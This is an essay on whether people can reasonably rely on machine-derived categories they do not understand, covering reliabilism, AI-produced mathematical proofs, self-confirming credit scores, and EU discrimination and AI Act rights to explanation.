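Relying on a category that nobody understands can be reasonable if people have tested it in conditions like those where they will use it, and would notice if the conditions changed. Understanding matters most in cases that nobody has tested. Philosophers disagree about how far good results can substitute for understanding. Mathematicians faced a similar question in 2026, when AI systems settled famous problems with proofs that nobody had yet understood.

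### What makes a process opaque

The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the idea of opacity into debates about computer simulation. Durán and Formanek (2018) quote his definition in *Grounds for trust*: a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know everything in it that matters to the result. This kind of opacity can disappear if the person learns more. A process is *essentially* opaque if human nature makes it impossible for us to know all of those things.

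Durán and Formanek take this to mean that people can't both see and check every step. Suppose a network does a billion multiplications to produce one answer. A computer could store them all for inspection, but someone who checked one every second without stopping would need about 32 years.

Julian Newman replied that opacity is a sign of bad software engineering, because a well-designed program consists of parts that people can check separately. His argument works better for simulations, whose parts people write, than for neural networks, whose weights come from training.

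Humphreys later described neural networks as representationally opaque. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), he and Ramón Alvarado asked whether some representations that match no familiar concept might be "permanently unknowable". They left the question open, but explanatory optimists deny this possibility.

A category can also be puzzling when the calculation behind it is easy to follow. A person can work through the steps of k-means on paper and still have no idea why the members of a cluster belong together.

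### Trusting what works

Reliabilists think that a belief can be justified because the process behind it works well, even if the believer can't explain the process. Alvin Goldman, who developed this view, compared such a process to a good espresso machine. One good cup might be luck, but if it came from a reliable machine, the next will probably be good too.

Durán and Formanek apply this view to computer simulations and describe four sources of evidence for reliability. Scientists can check whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match observations. They can see whether quite different models give the same result. They can consider how well similar methods have worked before, and what experts think of the simulation.

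A record of success is informative, but it takes many cases to rule out rare errors. Suppose a classifier gets 300 new cases right in a row. If it really made mistakes 1% of the time, the chance of such a run would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The run of correct answers is decent evidence that the error rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 correct answers in a row. Even that wouldn't help with cases unlike those in the test. Nobody could have predicted from KataGo's excellent record against strong players that it would lose to an amateur who surrounded its stones.

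Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and says that reliability depends on more than a track record. He discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. Its AUROC implies that, given one criminal and one non-criminal, it would score the criminal higher about 95% of the time. Durán argues that this doesn't justify believing that anyone is a criminal, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions that the network has no information about. He therefore also asks how well a system fits established scientific knowledge, and whether it survives debate and replication by other scientists.

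Requiring new categories to fit existing knowledge puts them at a disadvantage, as Goodman's rule about entrenchment does. Clumps of tumour cells beside fat would have fitted poorly when the algorithm first found them. A poor fit seems a better reason to test a category further than to reject it. Better tests might also have been enough to expose the problem with the face network. Its photographs of criminals came from the police and its other photographs from the internet, and Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West have suggested that it was mostly detecting smiles.

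Durán accepts that a system may be reliable only in some places. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its results agreed with the best judgement of local doctors.

The methods that show a system to be reliable must also be reliable themselves, which leads to a regress. Durán and Formanek require scientists to give reasons for trusting those methods too, but admit they can't say where the chain of reasons ends. In practice it often ends with something people can observe directly, such as whether a patient survived.

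### The link between a model and the world

Emily Sullivan argued in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that link uncertainty is a bigger obstacle to learning from a model than opacity. Link uncertainty is her term for a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon people want to understand.

A network that recognises skin cancer in photographs may be just as opaque as one that guesses people's sexual orientation from their faces. But doctors already have good evidence that the appearance of a mole is connected with cancer, so the skin cancer network can add to what they understand. Nobody has comparable evidence about faces and sexual orientation, so a correct guess teaches us very little.

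Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied that Sullivan is right only about a weak kind of understanding. To explain why a mole is dangerous, a doctor would need to know what the network had detected in it. This seems correct, but a doctor can have good reason to rely on the network without being able to explain this.

Even a model that is never wrong may work quite differently from the thing it predicts, as *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues. A shopkeeper might stack cans in a triangle, with one can in the top row, two in the next, and so on. One program counts the cans by adding up the rows. Another calculates *n*(*n* + 1)/2, where *n* is the number of rows. Both give 10 for four rows, and they agree for every other number of rows too, so nobody could tell from their answers which program works row by row, as the shopkeeper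 does.

Someone who wants only the total can use either program. But if the shopkeeper starts leaving out every third row, the program that adds up rows is easy to correct, unlike the formula. Similarly, a doctor who knows why a category predicts survival can better judge whether it will still predict it after a new treatment arrives.

### Letting an opaque model suggest ideas

Scientists don't have to trust a model they use only to find ideas. Eamon Duede made this point in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), which separates how people discover a claim from how they justify it.

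One of Duede's examples is a 2021 study of knots by Alex Davies and colleagues. They trained a network to predict a knot's signature, a whole number from algebra, using measurements of the knot's geometry. Three of the measurements mattered most, and the mathematicians combined these into a single quantity, the natural slope. They conjectured that the slope is close to twice the signature, with an error limited by the knot's volume.

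The conjecture was false, although it held in several large collections of knots. The mathematicians constructed knots that violated it, then proved a corrected version that includes another geometric measurement. The network doesn't appear in the proof, so people can accept the theorem without knowing how the network worked.

Goodfire's work on Alzheimer's disease followed the same pattern, because the researchers tested fragment length without the model that had led them to it. Duede's argument doesn't apply when people use the machine's category directly, such as when a hospital treats patients according to an unexplained risk score. The hospital then needs evidence about the score to justify relying on it.

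### Experts and instruments

People already depend on knowledge they can't check. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig described a physics paper with 99 authors. No single author could have carried out the whole experiment, so each had to trust the others. If that is reasonable, trusting an opaque machine might seem just as reasonable.

We can question an expert. A surgeon who doubts a pathologist's diagnosis can ask what the pathologist saw and what else it might be. Koberda and Kontorovich (2026), in *The Dialectical Theorem*, argue that answering questions in person is becoming one of the main ways for mathematicians to show that they understand their work. If AI can write excellent papers, a paper is no longer evidence that its author understands it. A language model can answer questions too, but its answers about its own internal representations are often wrong.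 Other methods, such as k-means clustering, produce categories but can't answer questions about them.

Experts also share most of our concepts. When a pathologist says that a patient has a tumour, the patient knows roughly what that means. If a machine classifies the patient as gloobish, there may be nobody who knows what would make that false. Careless experts can also lose their reputations or licences, whereas a machine has nothing to lose, although a company can be liable if the machine is faulty.

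A scientific instrument may be a better comparison. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) notes that scientists can establish trust in a method without understanding how it works, and refers to Ian Hacking's discussion of small dense bodies in blood platelets that show up under both electron and fluorescence microscopes. The two instruments rely on different physics, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if both produced the same false image in the same places.

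This reasoning doesn't require anyone to fully understand either instrument. It also applies to tumour cells beside fat, which pathologists and an algorithm identified separately.

### Illusions of understanding

Relying on a category is riskier when people wrongly think they understand it. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned in a 2024 article in *Nature* that AI could lead scientists to produce more and understand less. Scientists may mistake a model's good predictions for an explanation. They may believe they are considering every plausible hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit AI tools. They may also forget that a model reflects the choices of the people who built it.

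Earlier experiments make the worry plausible. In 2016 Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told people about made-up natural phenomena. Those who heard that scientists had explained a phenomenon said they understood it better themselves, although nobody had told them the explanation.

Later research suggests that AI can have a similar effect. Daniela Fernandes and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logic problems from a law school entrance test to solve with an AI system's help. The participants scored about three points higher than people who had taken the test without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points. This result shows overconfidence about test performance, not about scientific understanding.

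There is more direct evidence that research is narrowing. In 2026 Qianyue Hao and colleagues published an analysis of 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. But the research that used AI covered a range of topics about 5% narrower. This is probably because AI works best where data are plentiful, which draws scientists to the same questions.

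The reduction is small, and scientists who adopt AI may have differed from other scientists before they adopted it. The reduction still matters for machine-derived categories, because a pattern in a rarely studied disease may go unnoticed while many teams search the same large datasets.

### Murmurations

Mathematicians have turned a pattern that a machine learned into something they can define and prove theorems about. The pattern concerns elliptic curves, which are equations such as

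*y*² = *x*³ + *x* + 1

One way to study such an equation is to choose a prime number *p* and keep only the remainders after dividing by *p*. For *p* = 5, *x* and *y* can each be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. This equation then has eight solutions, where we would expect about five. Mathematicians record the difference as a₅ = 5 − 8 = −3 and do the same for other primes.

A curve's rank describes its solutions in ordinary fractions. A curve of rank 0 has only finitely many. The higher the rank, the more independent solutions it takes to generate the rest. Rank can be very hard to calculate, but Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee and Thomas Oliver found that standard machine-learning programs could predict it well from the numbers aₚ.

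In 2022 Alexey Pozdnyakov, a student working with Lee, tried to find out what the programs were using. He took large numbers of curves with the same rank and similar complexity, and averaged their values of aₚ for each prime. As the primes increased, the average rose and fell in a wave. The waves for ranks 0 and 1 were nearly mirror images. The four researchers called the patterns murmurations, after the flocks of starlings they resemble.

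In 2023 Nina Zubrilina proved a formula for such waves in a much larger family of mathematical objects, a small part of which corresponds to elliptic curves. In 2025 Will Sawin and Andrew Sutherland proposed a formula for elliptic curves themselves and proved a theorem about a closely related average.

Once Pozdnyakov had plotted the averages, anyone could check the pattern without the programs. It also involved familiar quantities, since number theorists had been calculating aₚ and rank for decades. They learned from the machine's success that there was something to look for. A pattern with no such simple description would have been much harder to extract.

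### Checking the Jacobian counterexample

In 2026 AI systems began producing proofs faster than people could absorb them. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture shows the difference between checking a result and understanding it. The conjecture was that if a map uses polynomials to turn one list of complex numbers into another, and is reversible near every point, then it is reversible as a whole.

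In July, mathematicians working with Anthropic's model Fable found a map in three dimensions for which this is false. The third number in its output is

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

This number is 0 for the input (0, 0, −1/4). For the input (1, −3/2, 13/2) it is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which is also 0. The other two numbers also match, so two different inputs give the same output, and nobody can recover the input from the output. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) published a computer-checked proof in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* on the day of the announcement.

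The check doesn't explain why such a map exists. About 1,300 coefficients have to cancel to make the map reversible near every point, but three general polynomials of the same degree would have only 360 coefficients to adjust. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao says the formula looks like "a massive miracle" when presented this way.

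Tao rebuilt the example, drawing on explanations that others had already found. The main idea is to multiply a linear expression by a quadratic one to get a cubic. For example:

*s*²*t* − *t*³/4 = *t* × (*s* − *t*/2) × (*s* + *t*/2)

Any one of the three factors could have been the linear expression, with the other two multiplied to make the quadratic. So three different starting pairs give the same cubic, and the multiplication isn't reversible as a whole. But it is reversible close to a known starting pair, as long as the linear expression shares no factor with the quadratic. If the cubic changes slightly, each factor moves only a little, so we can still tell which is which. The three factors correspond to three inputs that the AI's map sends to the same output, including the two above.

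The pairs still have too many dimensions, so Tao restricts them to a three-dimensional slice. The slice has to be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, and one type of slice is. Tao proves this by calculation but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. His account replaces hundreds of apparent coincidences with a simple idea and one remaining surprise. He also used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm calculations, so AI can help people understand a result as well as find it.

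Using a result in a new way is further evidence of understanding. After an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about points one unit apart, Will Sawin improved on the model's arrangement of points, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*.

### "Raw research data"

Other results have been much harder to understand. On 26 October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced new results in mathematics, computer science and physics. OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which says that waves can't stay extremely focused for long, and with it the Kakeya conjecture about turning a needle in a small space. They had also disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slowly computers must solve certain problems.

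The Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна reports in *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* that the models produced the local smoothing proof on 18 October and a version in Lean, a proof-checking language, the next day. Checking therefore took about a day, but OpenAI described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* describes the different approaches that the experts recommended. OpenAI published the mathematics for anyone to study. It also published the computer science result and asked a group that includes the people who proposed the hypothesis to explain it. A third group decided when to release the physics. OpenAI doesn't seek academic credit for the discoveries, and the people who write the explanations get credit for their explanations.

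A month earlier, a group of mathematicians had consulted colleagues and received more than 600 replies. Its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), include a section on papers "not yet understood by anybody". The group wants AI companies to cite earlier work, write proofs in a conventional style and fund efforts to understand them without directing those efforts. It also wants companies to report how many problems of similar difficulty their models failed to solve. That would help reliabilists in particular, because a success rate can't be calculated from successes alone.

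Mathematicians disagree about what a proof is worth before anyone understands it. Kontorovich sees no value in a database of verified theorems that no human knows. Koberda thinks an unread theorem has potential value, which becomes actual when people use or teach it. If a proof shows that a method of calculation always works, an engineer can safely use the method even before anyone understands the proof.

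### What a proof checker leaves to people

A program such as Lean checks that every step of a proof follows from the definitions and the rules of logic. People can then rely on the proof without reading it if they trust a fairly small checking program and make sure that the theorem means what they think it means.

Mistakes can still enter at that last point. In September, OpenAI released a Lean-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen and colleagues then found that the Lean code and the accompanying paper contain different arguments. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but someone who studied the paper to learn why the checked proof works would have studied the wrong argument.

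A correct theorem may also be about the wrong thing. OpenAI described part of its physics result as a completion of the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics. Peter Woit, a critic of the release, objects in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the theory in the manuscript has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs. A proof checker can't settle this because it takes the definition of the theory as given, so people have to decide whether the definition fits the physics.

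King (2026) notes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that proof establishes mathematical claims, while empirical science depends on experiment. For an empirical category, then, almost the whole problem is what Durán and Formanek call validation, rather than verification. A proof checker could verify that a clustering program assigns every patch of tissue to the nearest centre. It couldn't validate the claim that patients with many patches from one cluster die sooner, because definitions don't determine how long patients live.

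Unlike a proved theorem, a category that has predicted survival in any number of patients may stop doing so when a hospital buys a new scanner or doctors adopt a better drug. People who rely on a category they don't understand therefore have to keep comparing its predictions with what happens. This is easy for a weather forecast, which can be checked the next day, but much harder for a prediction of five-year survival, because doctors could use a failing category for years before enough results came in to show the failure.

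## What happens when machine categories are applied to people?

Applying a category to people can change their lives, sometimes in ways that make the category's predictions come true. Comparing predictions with outcomes is then a weaker safeguard, though it is the main one for anyone who relies on a category without understanding it. A pathologist's label affects a tumour only if it changes the treatment, but the way a bank's software classifies a borrower may directly affect the borrower's finances. European law gives people some rights to an explanation of such decisions, but little say over the categories.

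### Looping effects

The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term "looping effect" for cases where classifying people changes them, and those changes then affect the classification. *Issues in the Rhetoric of Science* gives the example of multiple personality disorder. Patients with this diagnosis often come to behave like others who have it, which seems to confirm the diagnosis. In physics, by contrast, calling something a quark has no effect on it.

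Hacking thought that looping makes kinds of people unstable, prevents reliable predictions about them, and separates the human sciences from the natural ones. Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, argues against all three claims, partly because some classifications of people pick out biological kinds. Laimann (2017), in *Capricious kinds*, thinks the real difficulty is that kinds of people behave unexpectedly. Many of them combine a base kind with a social status, which makes it hard to understand why they change or stay the same.

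Some loops depend on people knowing about the category, because people can't live up to a label or resist it unless they have heard of it. The legal scholar Wachter notes in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) that people often don't know they belong to a group that an algorithm has formed. They may still react to rumours. Someone who hears that lenders look for capital letters on application forms might start using them, whether or not capitals affect the model's output.

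A loop can also work through how institutions treat people. Hacking's example in *The Social Construction of What?* (1999) was hyperactive children, whom schools once put in classrooms with as few distractions as possible. This could change the children's behavior whether or not they understood the label.

Even bacteria can be part of such a loop, though they don't know they are being classified. When doctors classify a strain as harmful, people try to kill it, and the survivors may differ enough that doctors have to revise the classification. The philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi argues that Hacking hasn't shown that kinds of people are special in this respect. For machine-derived categories, loops that work through institutions seem more important than loops that depend on awareness.

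### A score that confirms itself

Suppose a credit agency's model sorts 2,000 people into two equal groups by how they move around a website. It predicts that 8% of group A and 2% of group B will miss a payment in the next year. Lenders therefore refuse overdrafts to group A and offer them to group B.

The two groups are equally good with money. In each group, 10% of people face a large unexpected bill during the year. One in five of those who can use an overdraft to pay it later misses a payment, compared with four in five of those who can't.

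| | Group A, refused overdrafts | Group B, offered overdrafts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Face a large bill | 100 | 100 |
| Miss a payment | 80 | 20 |
| Actual rate | 8% | 2% |
| Predicted rate | 8% | 2% |

The predictions are exactly right, but the refusals caused the whole difference. If the agency retrains its model on these records, being in group A will look like good evidence that someone is unreliable. Testing the category on new customers would give the same result as long as lenders kept refusing group A.

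Lenders could reveal the loop by offering overdrafts to 500 randomly chosen members of group A. About 10 of them would miss a payment, whereas the model predicts 40.

The example shows how such a loop could work, but it doesn't show how common these loops are. A real category might begin with a small difference that refusals then enlarge, and the records alone wouldn't show how much of the final difference the refusals caused. A loop can also make an accurate category look inaccurate. If a bank gave effective debt advice to people who were at risk, fewer of them would miss payments, and the prediction would seem wrong.

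### Groups that discrimination law doesn't recognise

People in group A might want to sue for discrimination, but Wachter argues that the law would probably not help them. EU discrimination law protects people on listed grounds, such as sex, ethnicity and age, but algorithms also form groups that match none of these. Some of these groups are easy to understand, such as dog owners and video gamers. Wachter calls others incomprehensible, either because the algorithm uses inputs that mean nothing to people, such as mouse movements, or because of where it draws the boundaries. For example, if a program clusters people by how often they use certain words online, anyone can understand the word counts but may not understand why the line between two clusters falls where it does.

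Wachter gives examples of Dutch insurers that charge more for flats with certain combinations of numbers and letters in their addresses, such as 4A, and of credit assessments that consider how fast someone scrolls through a website.

Such a group could gain protection by being added to the list of protected grounds, but the EU's Court of Justice has refused to add even groups that everyone understands. It ruled that obesity is not itself a protected ground, although it can sometimes count as a disability. In another case, a man's civil partner couldn't receive a survivor's pension because the couple hadn't formed their partnership before the man turned 60, when the law didn't yet allow it. The Court refused to recognise a new ground that combined age with sexual orientation.

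The other way is to show indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Poor conditions for part-time workers, for instance, usually affect women more than men. Wachter thinks people will rarely be able to connect an algorithmic group to a protected one, especially if nobody can say who is in the algorithmic group or what defines it.

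This may be too pessimistic, because a court doesn't have to understand a category to see whom it harms. If a lender's model refuses 30% of women and 15% of men with similar finances, the difference is evidence of indirect discrimination whatever the category means. An unfamiliar category may also closely match a protected one. Neural networks could tell men's retinas from women's when eye doctors knew of no visible difference, so a model could sort people largely by sex without anyone recognising it. In practice, though, a rejected applicant would need the lender's records to find the pattern.

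Some groups will still have no link to a protected ground, and Wachter sets out the case against protecting them. These groups have no history of oppression and no shared identity, and may exist only briefly. Discrimination law traditionally aims to prevent people from being regarded as inferior, which doesn't happen when a model refuses people in group A. On some views, even a random criterion might be fairer than one that depends on a protected trait.

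Wachter replies that the harm is the same, because people lose access to loans, jobs and housing for reasons they can't change. She calls this artificial immutability. People can't change their age, and they can't leave group A either if they don't know it exists, can't tell what puts them in it, or find that the criteria keep changing. Disclosure wouldn't always help, because a job applicant who learns that software is tracking their eye movements still can't do much to control them.

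Wachter goes further and says decisions should depend *solely* on characteristics within a person's control. That seems too strict. People don't choose to be made redundant, but a lender has good reason to ask about their income. The rule might also prevent a machine-derived category from helping someone with no borrowing history get a first loan. Wachter's requirement that a criterion have a proven or at least intuitive link to the decision is easier to defend. In the example, group A would fail this requirement, because its link with missed payments disappears once lenders stop refusing its members.

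### What the law requires companies to explain

People have better prospects under data protection law. The EU Court of Justice's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company. A phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) adds that the customer's credit score was good.

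In February 2025 the Court ruled that a company in this position must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell them how different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the company must also explain any discrepancy between the profile it used and the one it disclosed.

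Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a right to explanation. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, on a European Commission website, gives the text as it stood in July 2026. The right applies when an institution bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article can therefore cover a decision that a bank employee made with the help of a score. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

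Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, entered into force a few days earlier and postponed the main rules for the systems that Article 86 covers until 2 December 2027. It did not change or postpone Article 86 itself. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the amendments do not change other starting dates.

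In practice, the right may have little effect before December 2027, because the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses affected. It also explains that the Act will cover systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate rule for public authorities. A bank that keeps its present scoring system could therefore avoid Article 86 for years. The duty to tell people that an institution is using a high-risk system on them has also moved to December 2027, and people who don't know about a system are unlikely to ask for an explanation.

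National courts have already asked the Court of Justice what Article 86 means. Covington's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision Making* (2025) describes a Bulgarian case about whether consumers can demand the algorithm or a review by a human. EU Law Radar describes another case, about whether it is enough for an expert to have checked the AI's result. Smith wrote in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (May 2026) that neither case could yet succeed under Article 86.

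The question about experts matters most for categories that nobody understands. An expert's check may be good evidence that a decision is correct, but it doesn't tell the person affected what to dispute. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people can't challenge a company's decision if they can't find out why the company made it.

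### Can familiar words explain an unfamiliar category?

Familiar words can truthfully explain a decision even if they don't define the category behind it. Suppose a lender's model counts how many times an applicant corrects the form and how many times they visit the website at night. It multiplies the two numbers and refuses anyone whose result is above 12.

The lender refuses an applicant with four corrections and four visits, who scores 16. It could truthfully tell them that they would have got the loan with three corrections instead of four, since 3 × 4 = 12. But the lender also refuses an applicant with three corrections and six visits, who scores 18. The first applicant would be wrong to conclude that anyone with three corrections gets a loan, even though the explanation of their own refusal is correct.

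The Court suggested this type of explanation, and it doesn't require a name for the category. It works less well when the inputs mean nothing to people. A company might truthfully say that an applicant would have got the job if thousands of pixels in their video interview had been slightly darker, but the applicant couldn't use this information.

A company might describe a machine's category with a familiar word that only nearly fits. The lender could call its refused applicants "careless", although some of them correct their forms because they are careful. Even a well-tested name can leave out a lot, as "well-groomed" left out much of what the network used to predict judges' decisions from mug shots. The Court insists that the company explain what it actually applied, which should rule out an explanation that merely sounds plausible.

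If a company can't find an explanation that is both true and understandable, it may have to use a simpler model for decisions that the ruling covers. The press release sets out a procedure for companies that want to keep their methods secret, but none for companies that don't understand their own methods.

### Who can revise or retire a category?

A right to challenge a decision doesn't include a right to change the category behind it. People have sometimes succeeded in changing categories made by humans. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association stopped classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder, after protests by gay activists. The activists knew that the category existed, that it applied to them, and which organisation could remove it, whereas people in group A would know none of this.

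Control may also be divided between institutions. In the Austrian case, the phone company refused the contract, but Dun & Bradstreet produced the assessment. A company that buys scores can stop using them but may be unable to change how the supplier's model groups people. Article 86 requires the institution that uses a system to provide the explanation, even though the supplier may know more about the system.

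The supplier may not have chosen the category either, since retraining can change it. Suppose a model labels 1,000 of a bank's 10,000 customers "high risk". After retraining, it again labels 1,000 customers high risk, but only 600 of them are the same people. The bank's reports still show 10% of customers at high risk, and about the same share of that group may miss payments. These figures don't reveal that 400 people have lost the label and another 400 have gained it, perhaps without changing their behaviour.

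A change of this size is quite possible, since a similar share of diabetes patients changed subgroup when researchers recalculated the cluster centres from new data.

The bank's use of "high risk" resembles semantic deference, where a word applies to whatever the machine currently picks out. The bank then applies its existing policies to the new group because the group has the same name. If most people in the old group had several debts, the bank may have decided to offer everyone in it help combining their loans. After retraining, it could be making this offer to people with a different problem.

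A bank can catch such changes by running both versions on the same customers before it switches and counting how many change category. It should also keep the old version and record which one it used for each decision. Otherwise it may be unable to explain what it applied when it refused someone a year ago. It is less clear whether retraining alone counts as a significant change in a system's design. If it doesn't, an older system could acquire new categories and remain outside Article 86.

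Comparing two versions of the model won't reveal a feedback loop, because both may have learned from records shaped by earlier refusals. To find one, the bank would have to lend to some of the people it would otherwise refuse based on the model's output.
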